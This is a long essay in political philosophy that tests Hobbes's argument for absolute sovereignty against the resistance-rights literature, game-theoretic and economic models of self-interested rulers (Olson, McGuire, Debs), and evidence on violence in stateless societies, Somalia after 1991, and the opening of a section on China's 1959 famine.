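Sreedhar defends Hobbes by arguing that the right of resistance subjects retain is small. In *Is Leviathan a “rebel's catechism”?* (2010), she notes that modern readers easily dismiss him because they take him to forbid rebellion absolutely. She reads him as allowing subjects to resist in some cases, and even to rebel when their survival requires it, while remaining an absolutist. Curran (2019), in *Hobbesian Sovereignty and the Rights of Subjects*, sets out Sreedhar's reasoning to reply to it. Sreedhar holds that a sovereign can have absolute power without receiving absolute obedience. The sovereign does not need a condemned man to walk calmly to the gallows, since he has guards, or a son to execute his own father, since someone else can do it. In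 a well-run commonwealth such cases would be rare and would mostly concern punishment. Hobbes also keeps the right narrow by denying that anyone may resist the sovereign to protect another person.

Curran asks what happens in a commonwealth that is not well run. Suppose the sovereign orders a province to hand over its harvest, and the farmers expect to starve if they obey. Each farmer may keep his own grain. None may take up arms for a neighbour, but once they have all refused and face death for it, they may fight side by side. The sovereign could answer that the army needs the grain to defend everyone, and Hobbes does say that subjects may not refuse a dangerous service when their refusal would defeat the purpose of the commonwealth. If the sovereign decides whether it would, the farmers have no right worth having, and if they decide for themselves, a whole province is back to acting on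 private judgement. Meanwhile the sovereign may send soldiers against the farmers and does them no injustice as Hobbes defines it, so the result is a civil war in which neither side need have acted unjustly.

Sreedhar is probably right that a decent ruler would seldom meet this kind of resistance, but such a ruler would seldom run into legal limits either. People want limits on authority in case their ruler turns out to be bad, and a bad ruler is the one who gives many people at once reason to fear for their lives.

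Curran argues that Hobbes himself undermines absolutism in *Leviathan*. She points out that the rights he says nobody can give up go beyond fighting off an attacker. In chapter 15 they include the right to govern one's own body, to have air, water and freedom of movement, and to have whatever else a person needs to live well. In his earlier *De Cive*, he had allowed subjects at most a right of physical self-defence and said that they give up the right to resist. Curran therefore thinks he moved away from absolutism between the two books. She accepts that his sovereignty is undivided but denies that it is unlimited, because subjects stop owing obedience to a sovereign who "cannot or will not" protect them.

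Curran added the words "will not." Hobbes ties obedience to the power by which the sovereign "is able to protect" his subjects, and a tyrant may have that power without using it to protect them. Hobbes also writes in chapter 20 that sovereign power is as great as people can be imagined to make it, and Curran admits that her reading leaves an undeniable tension. She suggests that Hobbes was torn between the fear that weak government would bring chaos and the fear that people would lose the right to protect themselves. Mansell, in *Hobbesian resistance and the law of nature*, thinks that the recent reinterpretations do not clear Hobbes of the charge of contradiction.

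Some of the disagreement disappears if we separate what the sovereign may do from what his subjects must do. Chapter 21 leaves him the right to kill the farmers, and no human judge may call him to account for it, so in this sense his authority is absolute. But a right to command is normally a right to be obeyed, and the farmers have no duty to obey. Hobbes's premises therefore support a ruler whom nobody may punish, but they don't require his subjects always to obey him. Curran considers another limit, which Larry May and David Dyzenhaus defend, that the law of nature restricts the laws a sovereign can make. She observes that this restriction depends on his own conscience, and that even believers in divine right thought kings had such duties.

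Someone who argues from welfare without the covenant could reply that the farmers should starve if enough other people are better off as a result. Hobbes could not give this reply, because he asks each person to submit for the sake of her own life and comfort, and the farmers get neither.

### Whether every limit needs a higher judge

Someone must decide when Hampton's agent-ruler has gone too far, and the regress argument is meant to show that this person would be the real sovereign. Curran explains this as partly a matter of definition, because if sovereignty means the highest political authority, whoever can overrule the king must hold it. Hobbes adds at the end of chapter 20 that anyone who wants to reduce the sovereign's power must subject himself to a greater power.

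One power can be greater than another in one respect without being greater in every respect. A hospital pharmacist can refuse to dispense a dangerous prescription, and the surgeon who wrote it may be unable to overrule her, but she cannot tell him how to operate. Hobbes is right that each dispute needs a final judge if it is to end, but it does not follow that every dispute needs the same one.

Gregory Kavka, whom Curran lists with Hampton among the commentators who think Hobbes's case for absolutism fails, replied along these lines in *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986). Each branch of a government can have the last word on some questions and have to accept another branch's decision on the rest. The chain of judges can then go round in a circle instead of continuing forever or stopping at an absolute ruler.

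Ireland has a circle of this kind under its constitution of 1937. The courts can strike down laws that parliament passes. Voters can overrule the courts by amending the constitution in a referendum, but only parliament can propose an amendment. In a dispute over bail, they settled each question without fighting. The Supreme Court held in 1966 that judges could not refuse an accused man bail just to stop him committing more crimes, and it confirmed this in 1989. Parliament proposed an amendment in 1996, and the voters approved it. Parliament then passed an act that let judges refuse bail on this ground to people charged with serious offences, and judges still decided whether a particular prisoner met the conditions.

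Hobbes's sovereign is hard to identify here. The courts can overrule parliament, the voters can overrule the courts, and parliament can keep a question from the voters, so by his test each is both sovereign and subject. A Hobbesian might answer that parliament and the voters are sovereign together, since between them they can change anything in the constitution. But then the sovereign is two bodies that can block each other, which is very close to the mixed government that Hobbes called three factions. If this arrangement counts as an absolute sovereign, the regress argument gives no reason to prefer a king to it. If it does not, then a government can make final decisions without an absolute sovereign, contrary to the argument.

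The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart attacked a different step in the regress. His main target in *The Concept of Law* (1961) was John Austin, a nineteenth-century jurist who, like Hobbes, thought that law could not limit the sovereign who makes it. Hobbes assumed that a ruler who is subject to law must have someone above him with the power to punish him. Hart replied that many legal limits are not duties. If the law requires two witnesses to a will and a man signs his with only one, his will is invalid, but he has not disobeyed anybody and nobody will punish him. In the same way, a parliament that exceeds its powers has failed to make a law. A court may have to say so, but it can do this without the power to command or punish parliament.

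Hobbes's best reply is to ask who decides which body decides. Suppose the court says that a question belongs to it and parliament disagrees. Giving this dispute to a third body would only raise the same question about that body's authority. Hart answered that the chain ends in a rule that officials generally accept and follow, rather than in a person. He argued that even an absolute monarchy depends on such a rule. When a king dies, nobody has yet formed a habit of obeying his son, but people treat the son's first order as law because they accept that the eldest son succeeds. If an accepted rule can give one man all the powers of government without a further judge to uphold it, another can give some powers to a parliament and others to a court.

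A limited government can break down when its officials stop agreeing about the rules, and there may then be no one left to appeal to. Hobbes saw this danger. He noted in chapter 18 that command of the army is enough to make a man sovereign, and a court has no army. But a general needs soldiers who accept his command, and a king needs officers who agree on which claimant is king, so absolute governments can fail this way too. Whether limited ones fail more often is a question for the comparisons between countries.

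### What the premises support

Without the regress argument, the collapse premise is not enough to show that absolute authority is the safer choice. The premise is that divided and limited governments tend to end in war, and it includes no claim about how often absolute governments do. Hobbes also concedes in chapter 21 that sovereignty has "many seeds of a natural mortality" in it from the start.

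It also matters how much of the time people spend at war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year under a limited government is worth 10 to a typical subject, a year under an absolute ruler is worth 6, and a year of civil war is worth −20. Assume too, in Hobbes's favor, that absolute governments never collapse. If a fraction *f* of the years under limited government are lost to war, the average year is worth 10(1 − *f*) − 20*f*, or 10 − 30*f*. This is more than 6 as long as war takes up fewer than two years in every fifteen. So people might still do better under limited governments than under an absolute one, even if every limited government eventually collapsed. Hobbes could reply that limited governments collapse so much more often that the wars outweigh the benefits of the peaceful years. His conclusion about welfare would then follow, but it would depend on an estimate of how often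 governments collapse, which his reasoning about judges and sovereigns cannot provide.

Hobbes does give a good reason for people to have a final way of settling disputes, meaning one whose results the losers accept even when they think them wrong. The two farmers on the river need this, but a court whose rulings they both accept and constables enforce would be enough to let them farm in peace. The court would not also have to command the army, censor books or be free from removal by anyone else.

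## Models of how an unchecked ruler would behave

A court can settle the farmers' disputes because neither farmer sits on it, but an absolute ruler judges any dispute a subject has with him. Locke used this point against absolute monarchy in *Second Treatise of Government* (1690). He agreed with Hobbes that people need government because they judge their own cases unfairly. But "absolute monarchs are but men", he wrote, and a farmer whose king takes his land can appeal only to the king. Locke held that people with no common judge on earth are in the state of nature with one another, so an absolute ruler and his subjects have never left it. His main target was Sir Robert Filmer, who traced the power of kings to Adam's power as a father. The argument is a stronger objection to Hobbes, though, because he wanted a sovereign precisely because people lacked a common judge.

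Locke also thought that submission leaves the farmer worse off. He said that people who seek safety under an absolute ruler take care to avoid polecats and foxes but are content "to be devoured by lions". In the state of nature the farmer could decide for himself that someone had wronged him and fight back, but by submitting he has disarmed himself and armed the king. Locke thought it much worse to face the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 than that of 100,000 single men, because the commander's will may be no better than anyone else's, while his force is 100,000 times greater.

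Hobbes could accept much of this and still deny that the king is the greater danger. The 100,000 single men include the neighbour who wants a subject's field, while the king may never have heard of it. Locke's comparison shows that a subject has no defence if the ruler attacks him, but not how often a ruler would want to. Locke saw that rulers have some reason to hold back. He observed that absolute monarchs provide courts for quarrels between subjects, just as an owner keeps his working animals from hurting one another because he profits from them. He meant this to be unflattering, but it is also a prediction about how a selfish ruler would behave, and economists have since worked out how well such a ruler would treat his subjects.

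### The farmers' choice as a game

Game theorists describe a conflict by listing each person's options and using a number, or payoff, to show how good each outcome is for each person. In the tables below, the two farmers on the river can each keep the peace or attack. The payoffs are invented, and the first farmer's comes first in each cell.

| | Second farmer keeps the peace | Second farmer attacks |
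|---|---|---|
| **First farmer keeps the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First farmer attacks** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the second farmer keeps the peace, the first gets 4 by attacking and 3 by leaving him alone. If the second farmer attacks, the first gets 1 by attacking too and 0 by doing nothing. So the first farmer attacks, whatever he expects his neighbour to do. The neighbour reasons the same way, and they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. The political theorist Michael Taylor, in *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*, reads Hobbes's theory as one about prisoner's dilemmas, though he grants that the full account is more complicated.

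One complication is that a farmer in this game would attack even a neighbour he knew to be harmless, because he wants the harvest. That fits Hobbes's first cause of quarrel, competition, but it does not fit people who would happily stay within modest bounds and attack only out of distrust. An assurance game describes them better:

| | Second farmer keeps the peace | Second farmer attacks |
|---|---|---|
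| **First farmer keeps the peace** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First farmer attacks** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each farmer now prefers peace as long as the other keeps it, so his choice depends on how far he trusts his neighbour. If he thinks the neighbour will keep the peace with probability *p*, keeping the peace is worth 4*p* to him on average, and attacking is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Keeping the peace is better only if *p* is more than 1/2. Two farmers who both want peace will therefore fight if each thinks the other only 40 per cent likely to keep it.

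A ruler can change the best choice in either game by punishing attacks. Suppose he takes 2 from anyone who attacks. In the prisoner's dilemma, attacking a peaceful neighbour then yields 2, while keeping the peace yields 3. Attacking a hostile neighbour yields −1, while keeping the peace yields 0. In the assurance game, attacking yields 1 or −1, while keeping the peace yields 4 or 0. With these payoffs, any penalty above 1 makes peace the better choice in both games whatever the neighbour does. If the constable catches only half of the attackers, the penalty must be above 2. In the assurance game, even a penalty too small to stop every attack helps. If it lowers an attacker's payoff by 1/2 on average, a farmer will keep the peace as long as he thinks his neighbour is more than 25 per cent likely to do so.

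People may therefore need someone to punish attacks before they can safely be peaceful. But a constable whom the farmers elect and can dismiss would change the payoffs as much as an absolute king would. A Hobbesian may object that such a constable will not last, but this objection relies again on the collapse premise, which neither game supports. The tables also leave out what the punisher himself might do to the farmers. If a king stops all attacks in the prisoner's dilemma and then takes 2 from each farmer's harvest, each is left with 1, the same as he would have had in the war.

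### Roving and stationary bandits

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson recalled coming across a southern Italian villager's remark when he was a student. The villager said that monarchy was the best government because the king owns the country and, like the owner of a house, fixes the wiring when it goes wrong. The remark offended Olson's democratic convictions, but he could not simply dismiss it. Hobbes made a similar claim, that a monarch's private interest is the same as the public's. Olson's theory explains how much of this claim is true if the monarch cares only about himself.

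Olson agreed with Hobbes that a large population will not keep the peace by voluntary agreement. In a band of a few families, each family gets a noticeable share of the benefits of peace and can cooperate on the condition that the others do too. In a society of a million, a person who helps to keep order bears the whole burden of his effort and gets about a millionth of the gain. But Olson did not think a covenant solved this problem. He wrote that no one has ever found a large society that obtained a peaceful order through an agreement among its members.

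Mancur Olson's own explanation came from a book about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed people heavily but used his army to suppress bandits, and most people in his territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits. This seems odd at first, because a bandit gang leaves after robbing a village, while a warlord stays and robs it every year.

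Olson explained the preference by what each kind of thief has to gain. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because whatever he leaves will go to the next gang. The villagers then have little reason to grow more than they can hide, so there is soon little left to steal. A stationary bandit, who controls one territory and keeps other thieves out, gets more in the long run by taking only part of each harvest, since people will work for the part they keep. He also gains by stopping them from killing one another, and by building roads if the roads raise output enough. Olson concluded that self-interest leads a successful bandit to settle down and "wear a crown". He compared such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. This is roughly Locke's comparison to an owner of working animals, except that ranchers usually raise cattle to sell for meat.

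Even a stationary bandit does too little for his subjects, because he gets only part of what they produce. Suppose he takes a third of all output in tax. A bridge that costs him 100 and raises output by 250 would bring him only about 83 in extra tax, so he will not build it, even though the country would gain 150 more than it spent. In general, he spends only as long as each additional unit of money raises output by at least one divided by his share, which in this case is three units. The owner of a house has no such reason to neglect its wiring, because he gets the whole benefit of the repair.

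Olson thought the villager's comparison also failed because a landlord who charges too much loses his tenants to other landlords. An absolute ruler is more like the owner of every house in the country and of everyone's labour, so he can charge a monopoly price for all of it.

### How much the ruler takes

Martin McGuire and Olson gave the theory a mathematical form in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996). In their model, rulers who also earn a living in the economy they tax have a reason to tax it less. McGuire (2001), in *Failures in Governance*, restates the model with *F* as the fraction of market income that the rulers earn themselves. If the tax rate is *t*, they receive *F* + (1 − *F*)*t* of total output, which is their own earnings plus the tax they take from everyone else. A higher *t* gives them a larger share but reduces output, because people work and invest less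 when they keep less of what they produce.

As a simple illustration, let output be 100(1 − *t*), ignoring the taxes needed to pay for courts and roads. A ruler who earns nothing in the market has *F* = 0. His revenue is 100*t*(1 − *t*), which is greatest when *t* is 1/2. Output is then 50, of which he takes 25 and his subjects keep 25. He stops at one half out of pure self-interest, since a rate of 60 per cent would bring him only 24.

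If a group that earns a quarter of market income rules instead and pays the same tax rate as everyone else, it does best at a rate of 1/3. Raising the rate to 1/2 would increase its tax revenue from about 22 to 25, but reduce its own after-tax earnings from about 11 to about 6. A group that earns half of market income does best by taking nothing from the others. In this example, the best rate is (1 − 2*F*)/(2 − 2*F*) when the group's share of market income, *F*, is at most 1/2, and zero when it is larger.

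| Rulers' share of market income | Tax rate they choose | Output | Rulers' total income | What everyone else keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 1/4 | 1/3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The numbers depend on how quickly output falls as taxes rise, but McGuire and Olson proved that a majority earning market income always redistributes less to itself than an autocrat would. If the majority earns a large enough share of that income, it redistributes nothing and pays for the ideal amount of public goods, such as order and roads, which benefit everyone.

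A defender of Hobbes could point out that nothing in this model limits the ruling group either. It treats the others well because of its own earnings, so a king who owned a quarter of the country's farms and workshops would also choose a rate of 1/3. This is correct, and suggests some absolute rulers would tax much less than others. But the result also depends on the rulers paying the same tax rate as everyone else. McGuire finds that if they can exempt themselves, as an ethnic group in power might, they tax the excluded people exactly as an autocrat would. If the ruling half in the example taxes only the other half, and that half's output shrinks in proportion, the rulers keep their own 50 and take another 12.5. The others keep 12.5, down from 50 under equal taxation. A law requiring equal tax rates would prevent this, but nobody could enforce it against an absolute ruler.

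Olson's remarks about assemblies give Hobbes more support. Olson shared Hobbes's worry that narrow interests would profit at the public's expense. A typical lobby in the United States represents less than 1 per cent of the country's earning capacity, so it bears less than a hundredth of the damage it does and has no reason to stop until the country loses a hundred times what the lobby gains. Olson therefore warned against concluding that democracies always redistribute less than dictatorships. A parliament of such groups might treat the economy worse than a king would. In the model, rulers treat the economy better when they have a large stake in all of it, and a limited government does not always have such rulers.

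### How long the ruler expects to last

The stationary bandit taxes lightly enough to leave his subjects a living only because he expects to tax them again next year. Suppose his subjects own wealth worth 200, and he can either tax it for 25 a year, starting now, or seize it all at once and get nothing from it later. If his chance of keeping power from each year to the next is 0.8, he can expect to rule for five years, including this one. Taxing is then worth 125 to him, so he does better to seize the wealth. If the yearly chance is 0.9, he can expect ten years and 250 in tax, so he does better to leave the wealth alone. The two choices are equally good at 0.875, when he can expect to rule for eight years.

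Impatience has the same effect as insecurity. If the ruler with a 0.9 chance of survival also values next year's money 10 per cent less than this year's, taxing is worth only about 132 to him, so he will seize the wealth. Olson argues that an autocrat who expects to rule only briefly also gains by repudiating his debts and printing money. One with no concern for the future behaves like a roving bandit. Olson therefore thought subjects had good reason to mean it when they wished the king a long life, and to hope that he cared about leaving his son a prosperous country.

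A Hobbesian could use this to argue for obedience, since if rebellions and disputed elections shorten a ruler's time horizon, subjects who never resist him give him a reason to be patient. Olson admitted that elected leaders often have even shorter horizons than dictators, but he thought that property in a secure democracy depends less on its leaders' patience, because courts and rules of succession outlast them. In an absolute monarchy, nobody has the independent power to install the next ruler, since anyone strong enough to do that could also restrain or remove the present one. Each succession is therefore uncertain, and the uncertainty grows as the king ages, however obedient his subjects are.

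A secure ruler may also have reasons to keep his country poor. Alexandre Debs (2010), in *Economic theories of dictatorship*, points out that Olson treats a ruler's survival as independent of his policies, and so cannot directly explain why some dictators last for decades while their economies decay. Debs's own explanation is that dictators usually lose power to members of their own government, and a minister who makes a province rich shows that he could run the country. To prevent this, the dictator can move officials from post to post on short and uncertain terms, as Debs says rulers did in Mughal India and in Zaire under Mobutu. Like Olson's roving bandits, these officials then have little reason to invest in any province.

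Debs shows that a dictator may gain by wasting resources. If he runs the economy well, only a very competent official can expect to do better by replacing him, so a challenge is a sign of competence and people may support it. If he runs it badly, every official wants his job, so a challenge is no sign of competence and people have less reason to risk a revolt. This is a serious problem for Hobbes's argument, because the ruler in Debs's model has a rational interest in holding on to power that leads him to make his subjects poorer.

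### Why an unlimited ruler cannot promise

An absolute ruler who wants a rich country would benefit from promising never to take people's property. But Olson argues that nobody can fully believe this promise, since no court or other power in the country can make him keep it.

Suppose a merchant can build a mill for 100, and it will then be worth 200. If the ruler only taxes it, he gets 50 and the merchant keeps 150, so each profits by 50. If he seizes it, he gets 200 and the merchant loses the 100 she spent. The ruler wants her to build, so he promises not to seize the mill. But once it is built, he still gains more by seizing it than by taxing it. The merchant can foresee this, so she doesn't build, and the ruler gets nothing. Economists call this a commitment problem. A court that could stop the seizure would leave the ruler 50 better off, because the merchant would then believe his promise.

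The merchant is in the same position as someone in Hobbes's state of nature who carries out his side of an agreement first, because no common power can make the king keep his word. Locke complained that an absolute ruler and his subjects remain in the state of nature. One practical result is that they lose the gains from some agreements that both would like to make.

The ruler could leave one mill alone to earn a reputation that encourages other people to build more. This works if he values future mills enough, which again depends on his time horizon. A patient king may keep his word for twenty years and then break it when he falls ill or needs to pay an army, and merchants cannot predict when that will happen. Olson claimed that history has no example of a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who respected their subjects' property and contracts.

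England's public debt is the best-known test of this reasoning. In 1672 Charles II stopped repaying the bankers who had lent to him. In 1688 a revolution drove out his brother James II, and the new settlement put William and Mary under much firmer parliamentary control. The crown soon lost the power to dismiss judges at will. The economist Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that these limits let the government make promises that lenders could believe. The government owed about £1 million in 1688 and nearly £17 million in 1697, after years of war with France. The interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to 3 per cent in the 1730s. On North and Weingast's account, a king who depended on others for money, as Hobbes had warned against, could raise more than a king whom nobody could refuse.

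The main criticism is that lenders did not seem very reassured at first. The economists Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh reported in 2006 that interest rates stayed high and unstable for about four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars. If the new limits had made the government's promises credible at once, rates should have fallen much sooner. The growth of the debt is not decisive either, because the government also had a war to pay for. But it still had to find willing lenders, and a king with Charles's record might have struggled to borrow so much. The English case probably shows that limits on a ruler can strengthen his credit, but that lenders take a long time to trust those limits.

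McGuire and Olson's model also suggests a different explanation of the English case. Parliament represented landowners and merchants, who earned a good part of the country's income and would have suffered from heavy confiscation themselves. Lenders may have trusted Parliament for this reason as much as for the limits on the king. Olson traced the settlement itself to a stalemate after civil wars that had produced no lasting winner. By 1689 no group was strong enough to set up its own absolute ruler, so the leaders shared power in a parliament and protected themselves from one another with independent judges and a Bill of Rights. In Olson's account, the rivals stopped fighting by dividing power, which Hobbes thought led to civil war.

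### How far the ruler's interest extends

These models support the weak form of Hobbes's case fairly well. A selfish ruler who lives on his subjects' work has a strong reason to stop them from killing and robbing one another, and life under him is likely to be better than life among roving bandits. The models support the strong form much less. In the tax example, the ruler destroys half of what people could have produced and takes half of the rest, although he is rational and expects to rule forever. He would treat them better if he had a larger stake in the economy or could make binding promises, but absolute authority does not give him that stake and makes such promises impossible.

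Real rulers may also want things other than revenue. Olson called his assumption of rational self-interest a caricature, but he thought his results would survive more realistic assumptions. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that he treats the stationary bandit much like a profit-maximising firm, and doubts that Stalin and Mao fit. Olson has a partial answer, since a dictator who wants military power needs money for it, and Olson thought Stalin had found ways to extract a larger share of output than any earlier regime. But a ruler who wants to destroy a class of people or reshape the whole country may accept a large loss of revenue to do it. Motives other than greed can also make a ruler kinder than the model predicts, so subjects may fare better or worse than the figure of 25 suggests.

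A ruler's interest in revenue gives him a reason to protect only the people who produce it, and he would lose that reason if he could do without their work. Olson's stationary bandit forbids murder because all of his victims are "a source of tax payments". An old man who can no longer work pays no tax and costs money to protect. Hobbes made it the sovereign's duty to support such people, but a self-interested sovereign has little reason to do so unless their families would work less or rebel if he let them starve.

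## The historical record of life without a state and under one

If life without a ruler is as dangerous as Hobbes believed, even a ruler who lets the old starve may be better than none. Hobbes had little evidence for this belief beyond his own reasoning, and he had never visited the peoples of America he cited as an example. Archaeologists and anthropologists have since tried to measure how often people without a state killed one another, and historians have counted the deaths caused by civil wars and by governments that nobody could restrain.

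### How researchers count killings

Archaeologists mostly look for broken skulls as evidence of violence. *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions* (2025) uses records of 7,983 adults from the central Andes to count how many had injuries to the head or face. Falls can also break skulls. Giacomo Benati told Scientific American that his team, which studied ancient Middle Eastern skeletons, therefore concentrated on damage above the "hat-brim" line, where falls seldom cause injuries. If the bone has begun to heal, the victim survived the blow. An unhealed, or perimortem, injury dates from around the time of death and may have caused it.

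This method misses many killings, because a knife or an arrow can kill without touching bone. According to *Bioarchaeology and evidence of violence* (2024), only 68 per cent of people who die in assaults today have a skeletal injury. If 2 per cent of the skeletons in a cemetery have fatal wounds, the true share of violent deaths might be nearer 3 per cent. Archaeologists can also overcount violent deaths. At Sarai Nahar Rai in India, they classed three of eight well-preserved skeletons as victims of violence, but only one had a stone point stuck in the bone. The other two had small blades lying on or beside them, in earth that came from hearths full of such blades.

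Anthropologists who live with a group can ask how people's relatives died and learn who killed whom, which bones rarely reveal. But the groups are small, so one death more or less can change the homicide rate a great deal. In a band of 500 people, one killing every four years gives a rate of 50 per 100,000 people a year, about ten times the recent rate in the United States. Widerquist and McCall, in *Prehistoric Myths in Modern Political Philosophy* (2017), cite two published rates for the Hadza of East Africa, 6.6 and 40, and trace the gap to three killings by outsiders that one researcher counted and another left out.

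Anthropologists cannot observe a society that no state has touched. Outside police may have reduced killing, as they did among the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa, while settlers and alcohol may have increased it. Among the Ache of Paraguay, the rate of killing is 500 per 100,000 people a year, or 200 if deaths from conflicts with outsiders are excluded. Nobody knows whether the Ache would have fought other stateless peoples just as often if those outsiders had not been there.

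### Pinker's comparison and Ferguson's objection

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known comparison in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He listed 21 prehistoric cases in which war caused 15 per cent of deaths on average. He put the share for the whole world in the twentieth century at about 3 per cent, even counting genocides and man-made famines. His average yearly rates were 524 deaths per 100,000 people in stateless societies and about 60 in the twentieth-century world. On these figures, Hobbes was right that people are much safer under a state.

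In *Pinker's List*, the anthropologist R. Brian Ferguson (2013) reviewed each case on the list and removed one with no violent deaths, three with only one each, and three that repeated sites already listed. He considered the remaining 14 highly unusual. One is Crow Creek in South Dakota, where attackers killed at least 486 villagers in the fourteenth century, the largest massacre archaeologists have found. Several others come from the Pacific coast of North America, which was far more violent than most of the continent. Averaging such places is likely to overstate how violent prehistoric life was.

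Ferguson's criticism of the sample is convincing, but he wanted to know how old war is, so he had good reason to drop sites with a single killing, which could have been a private murder. Hobbes was concerned with the danger people pose to one another, so private murders matter to his question too. Ferguson also doubted the early date and high death count of Jebel Sahaba, a cemetery on the Nile. Science News' *Hunter-gatherers first launched violent raids at least 13,400 years ago* describes a later re-examination that supports the early date and finds signs of lethal raiding.

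Pinker objected in *Steve Pinker on John Horgan's view of war* (2016) that a "scattershot" record of thinly spread bands could not be overwhelming evidence for anything. He was answering people who think war is a recent invention, but the objection also applies to his own average. Gat (2015) still defended violent death rates of up to 15 per cent of adults. Ferguson, in Scientific American's *War Scholar Critiques New Study of Roots of Violence*, pointed to a later study that put killings at about 2 per cent of deaths in the earliest populations.

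More recent work on skeletons favours the lower figures for most places. *The state reduces violence, though unevenly so*, a blog post about a new review by Eisner and Peng, reports that in ordinary burial grounds an average of 1 to 3 per cent of people had skull injuries from around the time of death. It also reports that in the Fertile Crescent such injuries were rare among early farmers and became more common between 4500 and 3300 BCE, as settlements grew denser and more unequal. They became less common under the first centralised states, then more common again after 1500 BCE, probably because those states collapsed.

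The Nazca highlands of Peru come closer to Hobbes's description. Between 1000 and 1450, after the Wari empire broke up, people there lived in fortified settlements and fought one another constantly. *Leveraging Multi‐Isotope Systems to Investigate Conflict, Food Insecurity* (2026) reports skull fractures in 38 per cent of them and injuries from around the time of death in 13 per cent. The average number of injuries per person was eight times as high as in the preceding period. Women, children and old people often had wounds to the back of the head, which suggests attackers ambushed them or caught them running away.

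Life without a state can therefore be about as bad as Hobbes said, but in many places it was not. The early farmers of the Fertile Crescent are an especially difficult case for his view, because they had houses and stored grain that others could have taken.

### Whether everyone is better off under a state

Hobbes asked each person to submit for her own sake, so his argument depends on the claim that each is better off under the sovereign than she would be without one. A lower average rate of killing is not enough. Widerquist and McCall (2015), in *Myths about the State of Nature and the Reality of Stateless Societies*, call this claim the Hobbesian hypothesis and argue that philosophers have assumed it for more than three centuries without testing it. Even Locke, who disagreed with Hobbes about much else, wrote without giving evidence that a king in America was worse fed, housed and clothed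 than an English day labourer.

Widerquist and McCall accept that the average person in a modern state is probably much less likely to die violently than the average person in a small stateless society. But they deny that stateless life is so dangerous that anyone would take even the worst position in a state to escape it. The homicide rates they collect range from 1 per 100,000 a year among the Batek of Malaysia to 1,018 among the Hiwi of Venezuela. The rate for black men in Cleveland between 1969 and 1974 was 142, not far below the 166 for the Yanomamö of the Amazon, whom one anthropologist made famous as the "fierce people".

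This comparison makes Cleveland look a little worse than it should, because it compares only the men there with a whole people, and men are killed more often than women nearly everywhere. But the point holds even if the figures are only roughly comparable. A state can protect most of its people very well and still leave some in about as much danger as people in a notoriously violent stateless society, so a low national average doesn't give those people a reason to obey.

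Widerquist and McCall also explain how small nomadic bands can keep the peace without a ruler. They store no food and own only what they can carry, so there is little to steal. They share what they catch, and a person who starts fights loses the goodwill he depends on. Someone who fears his neighbour can often move to another camp. These conditions remove much of what drove the two farmers to attack each other. The explanation also fits Olson's view that a few families can cooperate where a million people cannot.

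A defender of Hobbes may reply that none of this would have helped seventeenth-century England, with its five million people, its barns and its landed estates. That seems right, and is a good reason to think large societies need courts and police. But Hobbes claimed that people with no common power are always at war, and the Batek are a counterexample. The anarchy premise is more plausible if limited to crowded societies with a lot of property, or to societies whose government has just collapsed.

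### Somalia before and after 1991

Somalia allows a comparison of life with and without a state in one country. Mohamed Siad Barre overthrew its elected government in 1969 and ruled as a dictator until rebels drove him out in 1991. No central government replaced him for many years. *Better off stateless* (Leeson, 2007) compares 18 measures of welfare from Barre's last years, 1985 to 1990, with the same measures from 2000 to 2005. Fourteen improved, two got worse, one stayed the same, and one, income per person, was unclear because the earlier figures were unreliable.

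| | 1985–1990 | 2000–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 46.0 | 48.5 |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 152 | 115 |
| Maternal deaths per 100,000 births | 1,600 | 1,100 |
| People in extreme poverty | 60% | 43% |
| Adult literacy | 24% | 19% |
| School enrolment | 12.9% | 7.5% |

The comparison leaves out the worst of the collapse. In the year after Barre fell, civil war and drought killed about 300,000 people. The people who starved in 1992 did not benefit from the lower infant mortality of 2005, and Hobbes's argument was mainly about people like them.

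Some of the numbers are also hard to believe. The share of babies with low birth weight supposedly fell from 16 per cent to 0.3 per cent, far below the rate in any rich country. *Somalia after state collapse*, by Powell, Ford and Nowrasteh, found that Somalia's economy had improved relative to those of other African countries while it had no state, but urged "extreme caution" about all the data. Leeson compared Somalia with its neighbours to see whether it would have improved anyway. Somalia did better than Kenya and Djibouti on life expectancy and infant mortality, but worse on both than Ethiopia, which had a government throughout.

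The most common objection is that Barre's government was unusually predatory, so almost anything might have been an improvement. It made gossip a capital offence, took all land into state ownership, and by the end of the 1980s spent 90 per cent of its regular budget on the military and administration. Leeson largely agrees, and says that a government with limited powers might well do more for Somalis than statelessness. The case is therefore weak evidence for anarchy, but it still counts against Hobbes's claim that even a very bad government is better than none.

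Somalia may not have been in a state of nature after 1991 either. Clan elders applied customary law, religious courts settled disputes and kept their own guards, and two northern regions set up weak governments. Nobody had authority over the whole country, yet by the late 1990s most of it was at peace. Hobbes would have expected the fighting of 1991 to continue until somebody won.

Somalia's history does not fit the case for absolute authority particularly well. Its elected government fell in a bloodless coup, and the dictatorship that followed ended in civil war. Leeson blames much of the fighting on the dictator, Barre, who had kept power by favouring his own clan and setting others against one another.

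### The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961

Barre's state was weak as well as brutal, so a Hobbesian could say that it never had the power a sovereign needs. The same could not be said of China in 1959. The Communist Party had no serious armed rival on the mainland, and no court, newspaper or election could check it. Mao Zedong dominated its leadership. Whether the sovereign was Mao or the Party, its authority was about as close to absolute as any modern government's has been.

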